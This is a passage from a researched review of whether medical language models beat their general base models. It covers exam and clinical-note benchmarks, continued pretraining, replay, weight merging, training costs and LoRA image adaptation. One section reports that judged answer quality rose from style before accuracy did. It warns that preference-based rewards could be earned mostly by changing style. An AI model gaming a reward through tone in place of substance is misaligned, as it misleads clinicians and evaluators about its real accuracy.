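The longer version of the study added three models from the Med42 medical family. It also added eight datasets built on clinical notes, because exam questions do not test clinical shorthand. One is CASI, the acronym test that Jia and colleagues used. In four others, the model must decide whether a full note records asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity.

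Without solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 28% of these comparisons, tied 36% and lost 36%. With three examples, they won 26.7%, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. The three-example figures come from only 30 comparisons on three datasets of short passages, because several full notes would not fit in the prompt.

Clinical Camel and Med42-v1, both made from Llama 2 70B, did far better than the rest without solved examples. They beat the base model on seven and six of the eight datasets respectively and lost on none, with gains of around 20 points on the full notes. But Meta had not trained this version of Llama 2 to follow instructions, while both medical models had trained on conversations or on questions with answers. They may therefore have learned more about how to respond to a question than about how to read a note. When the base model could learn the task from three solved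 examples, Clinical Camel beat it on none of the three remaining datasets and lost on two. Med42-v1 still won on two, so this explanation does not account for all of the gains.

None of the ten language models is known to have trained on clinical notes. The study therefore shows that adding biomedical text does little to improve performance on clinical notes. It does not test whether adding notes to the training data would help, though Me-LLaMA's large gain on MedLingo suggests that it would.

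Jeong and colleagues also tested whether medical models are better starting points for further training by fine-tuning both models of each pair with LoRA on each dataset's training questions. On exam questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, but their average lead was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Both kinds of model did well on notes after fine-tuning, even on datasets with only a few hundred training examples. A hospital with labelled notes would therefore have gained almost nothing by starting from one of these medical models. The team did not test full fine-tuning, which can give different results from LoRA.

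### Newer medical models

The newest base model in those two studies was Llama 3, from 2024. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. They left out the older medical models as outdated, so no medical model appears in both their study and Jeong's.

The table gives win rates on the benchmarks that can be scored automatically. A win rate measures how a model performs relative to others, so a gain of 0.05 does not mean that accuracy rose by five percentage points.

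| Medical model | Base model | Base win rate | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Warner and colleagues conclude that medical training helps on most benchmarks, but two of the four gains, those of AntAngelMed and Baichuan-M2, are doubtful. Another table in the same paper gives AntAngelMed 0.489 and its base model 0.487, a difference of only 0.002. Baichuan-M2, unlike its base model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which usually raises scores on these benchmarks even without medical training. A newer general model that also reasons, Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored 0.559, slightly above Baichuan-M2.

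MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, is the clearest success. Both sizes showed gains, and an updated 4B version scored 0.376, almost the same as the original. But the test did not meet Jeong's standard on prompts, because every model received the same prompt for a given benchmark. Hugging Face's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* warns that MedGemma may be more sensitive to prompt wording than Gemma 3, so tuning the prompts could increase or reduce the gain. The marking was more lenient than Jeong's. It accepted an option's letter, its full text or both, which should have removed many of the format errors that lowered the older medical models' scores.

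### One training recipe on six base models

If medical models differ in how much they improve over their base models, the cause could be the base model or the training. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) kept the training data the same and changed the base model. The study fine-tuned five fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights, and added Gemma 3 27B for comparison with MedGemma.

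The corpus had about 534,000 questions with answers. Some questions came from public medical question sets. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, generated the others from those sets, clinical guidelines and invented patient cases, and it also generated all the answers. Where the correct option was known, the model had eight attempts, and the team dropped the question if none was right. This removed about 8% of the multiple-choice questions.

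The exam average in the table covers four multiple-choice tests. HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model grades each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. IFEval tests general instruction following with 541 prompts. All figures are changes in points from the base model. The last row shows the effect of Google's own medical training on the same Gemma 3 27B model.

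| Base model | Exam average (95% interval) | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | +5.3 (4.2 to 6.4) | +10.0 | +4.6 | −20.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +4.9 (3.8 to 6.1) | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Apertus 8B | +3.3 (2.1 to 4.5) | +16.1 | +6.1 | −31.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | +0.2 (−0.9 to 1.2) | +3.5 | −3.3 | −5.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | −0.2 (−1.3 to 1.1) | +15.3 | +8.0 | −17.6 |
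| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−0.3 to 1.4) | +0.8 | −1.4 | −20.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, as MedGemma | +7.3 (6.4 to 8.2) | −0.6 | +0.8 | −1.3 |

Exam averages rose clearly for three of the six base models. Part of OLMo 2's gain came from answer formatting, because the marking program found no answer letter in 6.4% of the base model's replies and marked them wrong. With a more lenient program, OLMo 2's gain fell from 4.9 points to 1.7, while EuroLLM 9B went from no change to a gain of 1.7. The two Apertus models' gains barely changed.

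The losses on IFEval are a case of forgetting. Apertus 8B followed 70.1% of the prompts correctly before the medical training and 38.6% afterwards. A hospital that needs a summary of a certain length, or an answer in a format its software can read, might find such a model less useful than the original even though it has more medical knowledge. When the team had Qwen3.8-27B, another general model, write the answers instead of gpt-oss-120b, the two Apertus models lost about a third less on IFEval. Part of the loss therefore came from imitating the style of gpt-oss-120b rather than from the medical content of the data.

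EuroLLM 22B gained 16.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues do not count this as evidence of better general knowledge, because the marking program could not read 40.7% of the base model's answers, compared with 2.0% of its answers after training.

HealthBench scores rose for all six models, but their answers also got longer, which gave them more chances to meet the criteria. A standard adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers from Apertus 70B grew from about 3,250 characters to 5,060, which raised the deduction from 3.7 points to 9.0 and cut the model's gain from 10.0 to 4.6. After adjustment, four of the six models still had clear gains, while EuroLLM 22B and Gemma 3 had clear losses.

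### Jargon and overconfidence

A medical model that does well on exams may not understand medical terms better than a general model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune from the same family, on terms from patient records. In one test, the models had to choose the right definition of a term from five options. They performed about equally well, with the general model scoring 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

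In the other test, the models judged whether a term shown in context was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson is unlikely to understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The gap between the two models is too large to be chance. In 368 cases UltraMedical was wrong and the general model right, and in 367 of them UltraMedical had called an ordinary term jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction".

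The labels in this test are open to question. Medical experts had marked all the terms as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then reclassified some as ordinary because a program rated their medical definition as close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. When UltraMedical labelled such a term jargon, its answer matched the experts' label but not the program's. The result on definitions does not have this problem, and it also shows no benefit from the medical training.

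UltraMedical was also overconfident on both tests. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. UltraMedical was right less often than its higher probabilities implied, while the general model's probabilities were closer to its actual accuracy. Overconfidence could matter more than a few points of accuracy to a doctor who checks only the answers that a model marks as uncertain.

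To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Keng and Sun split each model's output into direct contributions from its internal parts. Mostly the same parts mattered in both models, but UltraMedical relied more on those that favoured the answer "jargon". Adjusting the parts' influence raised its accuracy on the second test from 53.1% to 56.1%, without retraining the model itself. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the relative influence of knowledge already in the model. This result comes from one pair of small models, though, and UltraMedical's training procedure may explain it as much as its medical data does. The researchers tried to train their own controlled version but could not get one reliable enough to test.

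### Reasons for the conflicting results

Differences in the training recipe explain much of the disagreement. Training on the MeditronFO corpus raised Gemma 3 27B's exam scores by 0.6 points, while Google's training raised them by 7.3 and lowered its IFEval score far less. A strong general model can therefore still gain from medical training. Google has not released MedGemma's training corpus, so outsiders cannot tell which part of its recipe made the difference. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also used a learning rate five to ten times lower for Gemma 3 than for their other models, because it is sensitive to such settings. The lower rate may have limited what it learned.

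A strong base model leaves less to gain. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned their pairs of medical and general models, the medical models made from Llama 3 beat their base models less often than most of those made from Llama 2 did. But a weak base model does not guarantee improvement, since EuroLLM 9B had the lowest exam average of the six MeditronFO base models and showed no clear gain under the main marking rule.

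The choice of base model can also matter more than the medical training. Medical training raised Apertus 70B's score over the four exams and HealthBench from 48.4 to 54.6, but Gemma 3 27B, less than half its size, scored 58.0 without any medical training.

A medical model can do better than its base model on one type of question and worse on another. MedGemma 27B gained a lot on multiple-choice exams but nothing on HealthBench before adjustment for length. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its base model on benchmarks that a program can mark, but better on open-ended ones, with a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516. MedGemma scored far higher on exams than the MeditronFO version of Gemma 3, but the MeditronFO version had a win rate of 57.1% against it when three language models judged the two on 516 cases written by clinicians. One of the three judges rated them about equal.

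Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, can create gains that do not carry over to new questions. It is easy to introduce by accident. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed 2,856 entries from their collection of public medical questions that matched test questions from MedMCQA and 1,000 that matched PubMedQA. Jeong and colleagues excluded the Med42 models from the exam comparisons because their developers had trained them on the same question sets. Contamination of a base model reduces the measured gain, because it leaves the medical model less room to improve.

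MedXpertQA, a harder exam that was not among the sources of the MeditronFO corpus, is a partial check on whether memorised questions explain the gains. Scores on it rose for all six base models, by 0.3 to 5.5 points. MedGemma 27B scored 25.2%, 8.3 points above Gemma 3 27B's 16.9%. This gain is larger than MedGemma's average gain over the four exams, so memorised questions from the older exams are unlikely to explain its success, though settling the question would require searching Google's training data.

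### MedGemma 2

MedGemma is also the medical family with the newest release. The first version came out in 2025, and Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes it as a set of Gemma 3 variants trained on medical text and images. Google trained the image encoder of the multimodal versions on de-identified medical data, including chest X-rays and pictures of skin and eyes. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), further fine-tuning improves the model on narrower tasks, such as reporting on chest X-rays and finding information in patient records.

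Google's own figures for the first MedGemma show large gains on MedQA. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications* reports that the 4B model scored 64.4% and its base model 50.7%, while the 27B model scored 87.7% and its base model 74.9%. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested the 27B pair themselves and got 87.4% and 76.9%. The gain shrank from 12.8 points to 10.5, mostly because the base model scored higher in their test.

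*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the second generation of MedGemma on 3 December 2026. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), it uses Gemma 4 as its base model and comes in two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token, and is meant for hospital servers and private clouds. The smaller, E4B, runs offline on phones and laptops.

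Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small MedGemma 2 model scored 82.3% on MedQA, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor. The predecessor is probably MedGemma 1.5, since the first MedGemma 4B model scored 64.4%. The small MedGemma 2 model fits on a phone and scored higher on this exam than the general model Gemma 3 27B.

MedGemma 2's improvement of 13.2 points over the older MedGemma combines the effects of a newer base model and new medical training. Testing Gemma 4 E4B on the same questions, with its own best prompt, would separate the two effects. If Gemma 4 E4B scored 75%, medical training would account for about 7 points of MedGemma 2's score, and if it scored 60%, about 22.

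MedQA is also a poor measure of this version's new abilities. Hughes (2026), in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, reports that Google trained MedGemma 2 to parse electronic health records as well as medical literature. Redacción Médica adds that it can calculate clinical scores and cite the guidelines behind its answers. If the training included realistic records, MedGemma 2 could provide a better test of whether clinical text helps than the models made from PubMed articles. MedGemma 2 and Gemma 4 would need to answer the same questions about real notes.

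### Medical models and the strongest general models

Besides a medical model or the general model it came from, a hospital can use a larger general model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Google. In the Medmarks tests, seven general models did better than the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, on the automatically scored benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate, 0.663, compared with 0.598 for Baichuan-M3.

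Baichuan-M3 came closer on open-ended tasks. Its win rate was 0.568, below those of GPT-5.2 (0.639) and GPT-5.1 (0.624) but above those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.471). Language models graded these answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on nearly every dataset, which could have favoured the GPT models. All four companies have since replaced these 2025 models with newer versions, so the results don't show how far behind medical models are now.

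Some hospitals prefer a model they can run themselves because of privacy rules and the cost of outside services. Even for them, a general model may be the best choice. Qwen3 14B Thinking, a general model that anyone can download, had a win rate of 0.544 on the automatically scored benchmarks, compared with 0.502 for MedGemma 27B, which has nearly twice as many parameters and extra medical training.

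## Experiments that track continued pretraining as the training data grows

To find out how much medical text a model needs, and whether some abilities improve sooner than others, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and test each one. Comparing only the finished model with its base model shows just whether the added training helped. Most of the evidence in this section comes from two 2026 studies in which a team at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, trained general models further on German medical text.

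### Filtering a corpus and training on it

Continued pretraining starts with a large collection of text from the target field. For their April study, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap …?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) filtered a public web collection of 428 million German documents. They used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to label about 260,000 of them by whether each was both medical and of high scientific quality. Three people checked 100 of these labels and agreed with about 91%. The team then trained a much smaller classifier on the labels and used it to filter the whole collection, which left 7.3 million documents with 5.1 billion words.

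In a test, 95% of the documents the classifier accepted were medical, but the share in the finished corpus may be much lower. Medical documents made up 19% of the test set, while the classifier kept less than 2% of the full collection. In the test, it wrongly accepted about 1% of the non-medical documents. At that rate, about 4 million of the 7.3 million documents in the corpus would not be medical. The team doesn't report checking a sample of the finished corpus.

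Filtering also cannot add the patient notes that the web lacks, and the instruction to keep only scientific, well-structured pages would tend to exclude clinical shorthand. These studies therefore test the effect of biomedical text rather than clinical notes.

Once the corpus is ready, training resumes with the same next-token loss as the original pretraining. Developers usually choose a low learning rate, which limits how far each step moves the weights.

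### Forgetting, replay and the critical mixture ratio

If the new corpus is entirely medical, the training loss no longer includes general text, so the model can get worse at mathematics or ordinary conversation. Replay reduces this forgetting by mixing general text into the new corpus.

Too much general text wastes computing power, and too little allows forgetting. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, looked for the best balance. If R is the share of specialised text in the mixture, they required that

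L_gen(after) ≤ L_gen(before) + ε

L_dom(after) < L_dom(before)

where L_gen is the loss on general text, L_dom is the loss on specialised text, and ε is a small tolerance, set at 0.05. The general loss also had to level off or start falling before the end of training. The critical mixture ratio is the largest R that meets these conditions.

The team trained four models from scratch on 200 billion tokens of Chinese text, English text and computer code, then trained them further on 20 billion tokens of financial and general text mixed in various proportions. They fitted curves to the losses to estimate the critical ratio for each model.

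| Parameters | Critical share of financial text |
|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% |
| 940 million | 34.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% |

Larger models tolerated a higher proportion of specialised text, probably because they have more capacity to hold both general and specialised knowledge. The smallest model also tolerated a higher proportion of academic papers (36.7%) than of financial text. Academic papers made up about 10% of its original corpus, a larger share than finance. Clinical notes are rarer than either in web corpora, so they would presumably need more replay.

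At a ratio of 47.8%, replay more than doubles the length of training, because a developer with 9.5 billion tokens of specialised text would have to add 10.4 billion tokens of general text. Gu and colleagues could replay text from the collection they had used for pretraining, which most developers cannot do. Someone adapting Llama 2, whose corpus is not public, has to guess at a substitute. The study measured only loss, so it does not show whether a model at the critical ratio keeps its accuracy on actual tasks.

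Loss on general data rose early in training and then fell, so a test early in a run can overstate how much the model will have forgotten by the end.

### Merging the adapted model with the original

Both German studies used model merging instead of replay. They started from models that could already follow instructions, an ability that further training can damage, as it did in several MeditronFO models. After continued pretraining, they combined the new weights with the original ones by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP).

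Let u be a block of the original weights, written as a list of numbers, and let v be the same block in the adapted model. The angle θ between them is given by cos θ = u · v / (|u| |v|). The merged block is

w = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] u + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] v

where t = 0 gives the original weights and t = 1 the adapted ones. Take a toy example with u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and t = 0.5. The angle is 90 degrees, both factors are 0.71, and the merged block is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1 like u and v. An ordinary average gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 29% shorter.

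The angle between a model and its adapted version is usually far smaller than 90 degrees. At 10 degrees, an ordinary average of the two would be only 0.4% too short, so most of the benefit of merging probably comes from combining the models rather than from correcting that length.

The team varied t across layers. In the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, t went from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it went from 1 to 0.

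*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), the November study, shows what merging can repair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a German version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last row comes from the April study.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
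| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.0 | 53.8 | 56.9 |

Qwen3 4B lost 13 points during continued pretraining and recovered all of them after merging. Mistral Small, the largest model, recovered only 3 of the 11 points it had lost. Averaged over five general tests, the merged versions of all eight models in the November study did at least as well as the originals.

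Small differences on these tests deserve caution, because the same team measured the unmodified Qwen2.5 7B at 58.2% on the mathematics problems in the April study and 48.0% in the November study.

### Eight models and 18 checkpoints

The November study used the filtered German corpus from April, which has 9.5 billion tokens. The team trained four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion) for one pass through the corpus. They saved 18 checkpoints per model, more frequently at the start of training, and merged each checkpoint with the original model before testing it.

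One set of tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions from German versions of medical exams. The other measured the quality of free-text answers to 216 medical prompts. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini compared the checkpoint's answer with the original model's and picked the better one or declared a tie. The team shuffled the order of the answers, because model judges can favour whichever comes first, and converted the verdicts into a quality score.

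To measure how fast each score rose, Doll and colleagues fitted this curve:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score flattens out, and τ sets how quickly the score approaches that level. The model reaches 90% of its total gain at x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The team dropped models whose scores the curve fitted poorly.

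| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| Judged answer quality | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in word use | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Exam accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

Judged quality levelled off after about half as much training as exam accuracy did. A model that followed both median curves would make 90% of its gain in judged quality by 1.7 billion tokens, but only 67% of its gain in exam accuracy. Testing only before and after the full run would show that both scores had risen, but not that judged quality levelled off sooner.

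Judged quality probably levelled off sooner than the other measure, but this is uncertain. It levelled off first in five of the six models with usable curves for both measures, and the median difference was 1.5 billion tokens (95% interval −0.3 to 3.9 billion, p = 0.06). With only six models, the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.03 even if all six had agreed, so a decisive result was unlikely.

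A developer also cannot use the curves to determine exactly when to stop training. The learning rate fell gradually over the whole 9.5 billion tokens, so the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens came partway through the decay. In a run planned to end at 2 billion tokens, the learning rate would have fallen sooner and the score might have been different.

### Sounding medical before knowing more

The early gains in judged quality seem to come mostly from style. When the same judge rated separate qualities of each answer, helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early. Factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training, most visibly in the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, and closely followed their exam scores.

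A measurement that did not rely on a judge gave a similar result. The team counted how often each token appeared in a model's answers and measured how far these frequencies had moved from the original model's. Most of the change happened within the first 2 billion training tokens, so the models' wording settled long before their exam scores did. This method measures vocabulary, not the quality of the answers.

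The team also used 180 conversations from HealthBench, which marks answers against physicians' criteria. Only two of the eight models finished above their starting scores. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, and Qwen3 0.6B from about 0.01 to no more than 0.05. These two also had the clearest gains on the exams. Qwen3 4B ended below its starting score on HealthBench, even though GPT-5 mini preferred its free-text answers to the original model's.

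This matters for safety because people may take a professional tone as a sign of knowledge. A hospital that stopped training when judged quality levelled off could have a model that writes like a medical reference but still makes many of its earlier mistakes. Doll and colleagues recommend against using a judge's preferences alone to decide whether a model is ready. They raise a similar concern about training methods that use such preferences as a reward, since a model could earn most of the reward by changing its style.

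Tracking can also prevent the opposite mistake of giving up too early. The HealthBench score of Qwen2.5 7B dipped in the middle of training and rose above its starting point only late in the run, so a team that tested it halfway through might have stopped. But the scores came from 180 conversations, so some of these changes could be noise.

The judge is a weak point. The team chose GPT-5 mini by comparing its verdicts on 100 pairs of answers with those of GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model. No physicians took part, so the comparison shows only that two related models agree. Judges may also favour longer answers, and the team doesn't report correcting for length.

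Translation adds more uncertainty. Professionals translated some of the exam questions, but machines translated the rest, along with the free-text prompts and 151 of the 180 HealthBench conversations. A translated American exam does not test whether a model has learned German guidelines or drug names. The original English questions may also have been in Qwen's pretraining corpus, which is not public, and a model can use an answer memorised in one language to respond in another.

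### Adapted 7B models against larger general models

In the April study, Doll and colleagues tested whether a small adapted model could compete with a general model more than three times its size. They adapted two models with about 7 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, with two passes through the medical corpus. They also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the same number of tokens of unfiltered German web text. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four medical exam sets.

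| Model and training text | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, medical | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unfiltered | 59.1 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B, medical | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Adaptation cut Qwen2.5 7B's gap to the unmodified 24B model from 12.9 points to 6.7. The adapted model was close to the 24B model on questions about anatomy and clinical knowledge, but still 15 points behind on MedQA. When GPT-4.1 mini judged their free-text answers, the 7B model still lost most of the comparisons, although adaptation raised the share it won from 9% to 31%.

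Much of the gain did not come from medical text. The copy trained on unfiltered text improved by 3.9 points after merging, even though the classifier found that fewer than 1% of its documents were medical. More practice with German probably explains much of this improvement. The medical version improved by 6.2 points, 2.3 more than the unfiltered copy, but each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the size of the benefit from the medical corpus is uncertain. On MedQA, the two versions were practically equal. The November study had no unfiltered-text control, so its gains also combine learning German with learning medicine.

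After adaptation, Mistral 7B's exam average rose by almost 7 points, but the model also developed a serious fault. GPT-4.1 examined 216 of its answers and found that 207 mixed languages without being asked to, compared with 12 before adaptation. A German doctor would notice this immediately, but the exams did not detect it because they were multiple choice and required no written German. Qwen2.5 7B did not develop this fault, and the number of its answers with spelling errors fell from 118 to 41.

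GPT-4.1 also rated both adapted 7B models as less prone to hallucination and overconfidence, which seems to conflict with the concern about style. No clinician checked these ratings, which depend on whether GPT-4.1 could recognise a confident medical error. The adapted models' answers were also longer, which made them less likely to omit something important but more likely to be wordy.

Adapting the 24B model was not clearly worthwhile. Its exam average rose by 3 points, but the judge preferred the original model's free-text answers. The team used the same merging settings for every model, so settings chosen for the 24B model might have worked better.

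The November study found a similar pattern within the Qwen2.5 family. After German medical training, the 7B model's preference score against the unmodified 14B model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. The 3B model's score against the unmodified 7B model rose only from 0.07 to 0.16. These comparisons can help a hospital choose which model to run, but they provide little evidence on how much size matters after adaptation, because the larger models received no German medical training.

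### The cost of a training run

Researchers often estimate the computing needed for training with the formula

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 9.5 billion tokens,

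C = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (9.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations

which matches the figure Doll and colleagues report. They trained this model in just over 31 hours on eight Nvidia H100 accelerators, or 251 accelerator-hours. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), renting an H100 cost about $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, the four Qwen2.5 runs would cost the following amounts.

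| Model | Operations | H100 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | $86 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 67 | $198 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 126 | $371 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 251 | $740 |

Rental prices vary between providers. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the price of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. The 7B run would cost about $690 at the lower price and $890 at the higher one.

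The smallest model seems to improve most for the computing it uses. Its judged quality rose by 63 percentage points per 10²⁰ operations, compared with 5 for the 7B model. The total gain was about 13 points for the smallest model and 20 for the 7B model, which used 20 times as much computing. But the smallest model's exam accuracy ended slightly below where it began, so a hospital that spent $86 on it would have changed the model's style without improving its exam accuracy.

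A project takes more compute and money than its final training run. Sorting the German web collection took about 400 accelerator-hours on older A100 chips, and developers must also pay for staff, testing and failed attempts. Hardware also makes a large difference to the number of accelerator-hours needed. The April run of Qwen2.5 7B, on A100s with little memory, took 4,096 accelerator-hours, about 16 times as many as the November run, but processed only 2.3 times as many tokens.

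Even so, continued pretraining takes far less compute than training a general model. By the same formula, pretraining Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about 2,100 times as many as the 7B medical run.

### Law, accounting, code and finance

Specialised text can also help in fields outside medicine. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) compared specialised and general training on the same computing budget in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*. They filtered 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text to get three collections of 8.4 billion tokens each, covering law, medicine and accounting. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on each collection and on the unfiltered text. Every model received about 58.7 billion tokens, so the specialised models went through their text seven times and the general ones once.

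The team tested the models on recent Brazilian professional exams. They measured perplexity, which here is one divided by the probability a model assigns to the correct letter, and averaged it over all questions. A probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and 0.01 gives 100. A few confident errors can therefore outweigh many good answers, so a lower average perplexity does not always mean more correct answers.

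Specialised models had lower perplexity than general ones in all three fields and at every size. In law, the largest specialised model reached its best result after 12.6 billion tokens and needed 4.3 times less compute than its general counterpart. The smallest took 33.6 billion tokens and needed only 1.6 times less compute than its counterpart. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had expected larger models to gain less from specialising because they have room for both general and specialised knowledge.

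Larger specialised models also lost less performance than the general ones on an English test of broad knowledge, apparently because they reached their best result after fewer training steps. General training worked better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, which suggests that the filter had selected text by subject as well as quality.

The team chose each model's best checkpoint by its result on the professional exam, so the savings are what a developer could achieve by knowing exactly when to stop training. The web collection held so little relevant text on medicine and accounting that the team had to accept pages rated only 1.4 and 1.0, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 5. Specialisation helped even with this weaker material.

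Much longer training runs have produced larger effects. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on computer code. Its 7B version received 500 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 50 times as many as the German medical models received, and matched Llama 2 70B on programming tests. They also describe the SaulLM family of legal models, the first of which was made by training Mistral 7B on 30 billion tokens of legal text and beat its base model on legal tests. The developers later trained versions with 54 and 141 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens. These generally did better, but on some tasks performance fell as the models grew.

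The alternative to continued pretraining is to train a specialised model from the start. A well-known early example is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained in 2023 on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It beat open general models of similar size on most financial tasks, but GPT-4, a general model released the same month, did better on several of them, including answering questions about company reports. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so this result does not show that the financial text was useless, but it does show how quickly an expensive specialised model can fall behind. Continued pretraining reduces that risk, because a team that has kept its filtered corpus can repeat the training whenever a better base model appears.

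## Experiments on adapting image models and on training them from scratch

Continued pretraining works for both text and images, but it is only one of four ways to get a model for an image task.

| Option | What it trains | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with a head | Only the head | Labelled images |
| Fine-tuning | The head, plus either the whole encoder or small LoRA matrices | Labelled images |
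| Continued pretraining | The whole encoder, then a head | Many images, with or without reports, then labelled images for the head |
| Task-specific training | A new network, from random weights | Labelled images |

Task-specific training with nnU-Net beat a frozen DINOv3 on every CT and MRI segmentation task in the benchmark described earlier. Adapting the encoder changes this result, at least on images from other hospitals.

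### How LoRA works

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by one or more weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and learns a change to add to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The engineer chooses the rank r, which is usually small, and α, which scales the change.

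In the smallest DINOv2 model, a typical weight matrix is 384 by 384 and has 147,456 weights. At rank 4, LoRA's matrices B and A have 1,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 3,072 numbers, about 2% as many as the original matrix has. At rank 32, it trains 24,576, or about 17%.

The smaller number of weights limits what the layer can learn. B reduces the layer's input to r weighted sums, and A turns those sums into an adjustment to the output. At rank 4, the adjustment therefore depends on four numbers. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. After training, the engineer can add the change to W permanently, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

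### Adapted DINOv2 against U-Nets

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared fine-tuning with task-specific training for outlining polyps in colonoscopy images, lesions in breast ultrasound, and skin lesions in magnified photographs. They adapted the smallest DINOv2 with LoRA at rank 32 and gave it a head of only 385 weights. They also trained two U-Nets, the standard type of network for medical segmentation, from random weights, using nnU-Net's training recipe. Each had about 8 million weights; one was plain and the other had extra "residual" connections.

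The table gives average Dice scores on held-out images from the training source and on images from other collections.

| Task and training images | Test images | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | DINOv2 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps (1,305) | Same source | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| Polyps (1,305) | Other collections | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.734 |
| Breast (479) | Same source | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
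| Breast (479) | Other collections | 0.643 | 0.622 | 0.709 |
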